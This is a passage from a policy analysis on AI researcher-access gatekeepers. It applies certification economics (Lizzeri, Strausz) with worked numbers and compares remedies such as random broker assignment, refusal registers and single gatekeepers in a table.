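Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only their sellers know the value. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers with products worth more than 50 pay it, and the rest sell uncertified for 25, the average value of uncertified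 products. Averaged over all sellers, the certifier earns 12.5 per seller.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, they will pay nothing for it and 50, the average value, for a certified one. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 for a certificate. The certifier can earn four times as much while telling buyers nothing about individual products.

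A rival could undo this by offering to publish the exact values of the best products. The sellers of those products would leave the gatekeeper, the average value of the remaining products would fall, and the next-best sellers would then want to leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure, much as S&P's entry gave customers more information about strong insurers.

A monopoly access broker might similarly issue a bare approval that did not tell developers whether a researcher could safely handle deeper access. But a public gatekeeper need not maximise profit, and a law could require more detail. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two US appliance labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that a product meets a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives the product's exact energy use. However, *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that imprecise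 disclosure can help a certifier resist bribes.

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, gives an argument for monopoly. In the model, the certifier can take a bribe to give a poor product a top grade, but buyers discover the lie after using the product and never trust the certifier again. This is the earlier reputation argument, except that detection is certain.

The earlier numbers also fit a simple version of Strausz's model, in which certification costs nothing and the certifier keeps the whole bribe. A product with a top grade sells for 100 and an uncertified one for 25, so the seller of a poor product will pay up to 75 for a false grade. An honest monopoly certifier that sees one seller a year earns 12.5 a year on average. At a discount rate of 10%, its future profits are worth 125, so it refuses the bribe. If two certifiers split the market at the same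 fee, each one's future profits are worth only 62.5, less than the bribe of 75, so each would accept the bribe. Price competition would make the problem worse by cutting their profits further.

Strausz finds that a certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest. A higher fee leaves more good products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products. The seller of a poor product then gains less from a false grade and will offer a smaller bribe.

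Strausz's argument depends on buyers catching the certifier and taking their business away. A lenient access broker might escape detection for years, and a gatekeeper with a legal monopoly might keep its position even after a scandal. The argument therefore supports a single gatekeeper only if somebody can replace it, for example at the end of a fixed term.

Besides the delays and uncorrected refusals mentioned at the start, a single gatekeeper would be easier to pressure, because a government or developer that wanted to exclude critics would need to influence only one body. An independent appeal panel would help refused applicants, but not people who never applied because they expected to be refused. Fathom treats the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market as an open question for AI verification too.

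### The designs compared

The table includes random assignment and pooled payment alongside the remedies discussed here.

| Design | Effect on shopping | Effect on catering | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of brokers | Stops it, if reapplications return to the same broker | Removes the reward of winning more applicants | Slower decisions, and no choice of a specialist |
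| Flat fees from a pooled fund | None | Removes the bonus for each approval, but a lenient broker can still attract more applicants | Brokers may do too little work unless somebody repeats their checks |
| Minimum rules and inspection | None | Limits it where inspectors can verify the work | Misses poor judgement, and the overseer may become lenient |
| Register of refusals | Exposes it | Little | Copied mistakes, loss of privacy and possible blacklisting |
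| One final decision for each developer | Stops it for that developer's models | Brokers can no longer approve anyone, but the final body can still yield to pressure | Queues, and heavy demands on applicants |
| Liability and insurance | Little | Makes careless approvals expensive | Weak for very large or untraceable harms, and may cause excessive caution |
| Single gatekeeper | Stops it, except for repeat applications to the same body | Removes the fear of losing applicants to a rival | Delay, a single point of pressure and no alternative for refused applicants |

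Minimum rules and a register work better together because each covers the other's main gap. The rules limit catering, and the register exposes shopping. Neither would do much about poor judgement that all the brokers shared. Inspectors could also use the register to find a broker that kept approving people whom others had refused, but they would need to read the files to tell whether it was lenient or had corrected the others' mistakes.
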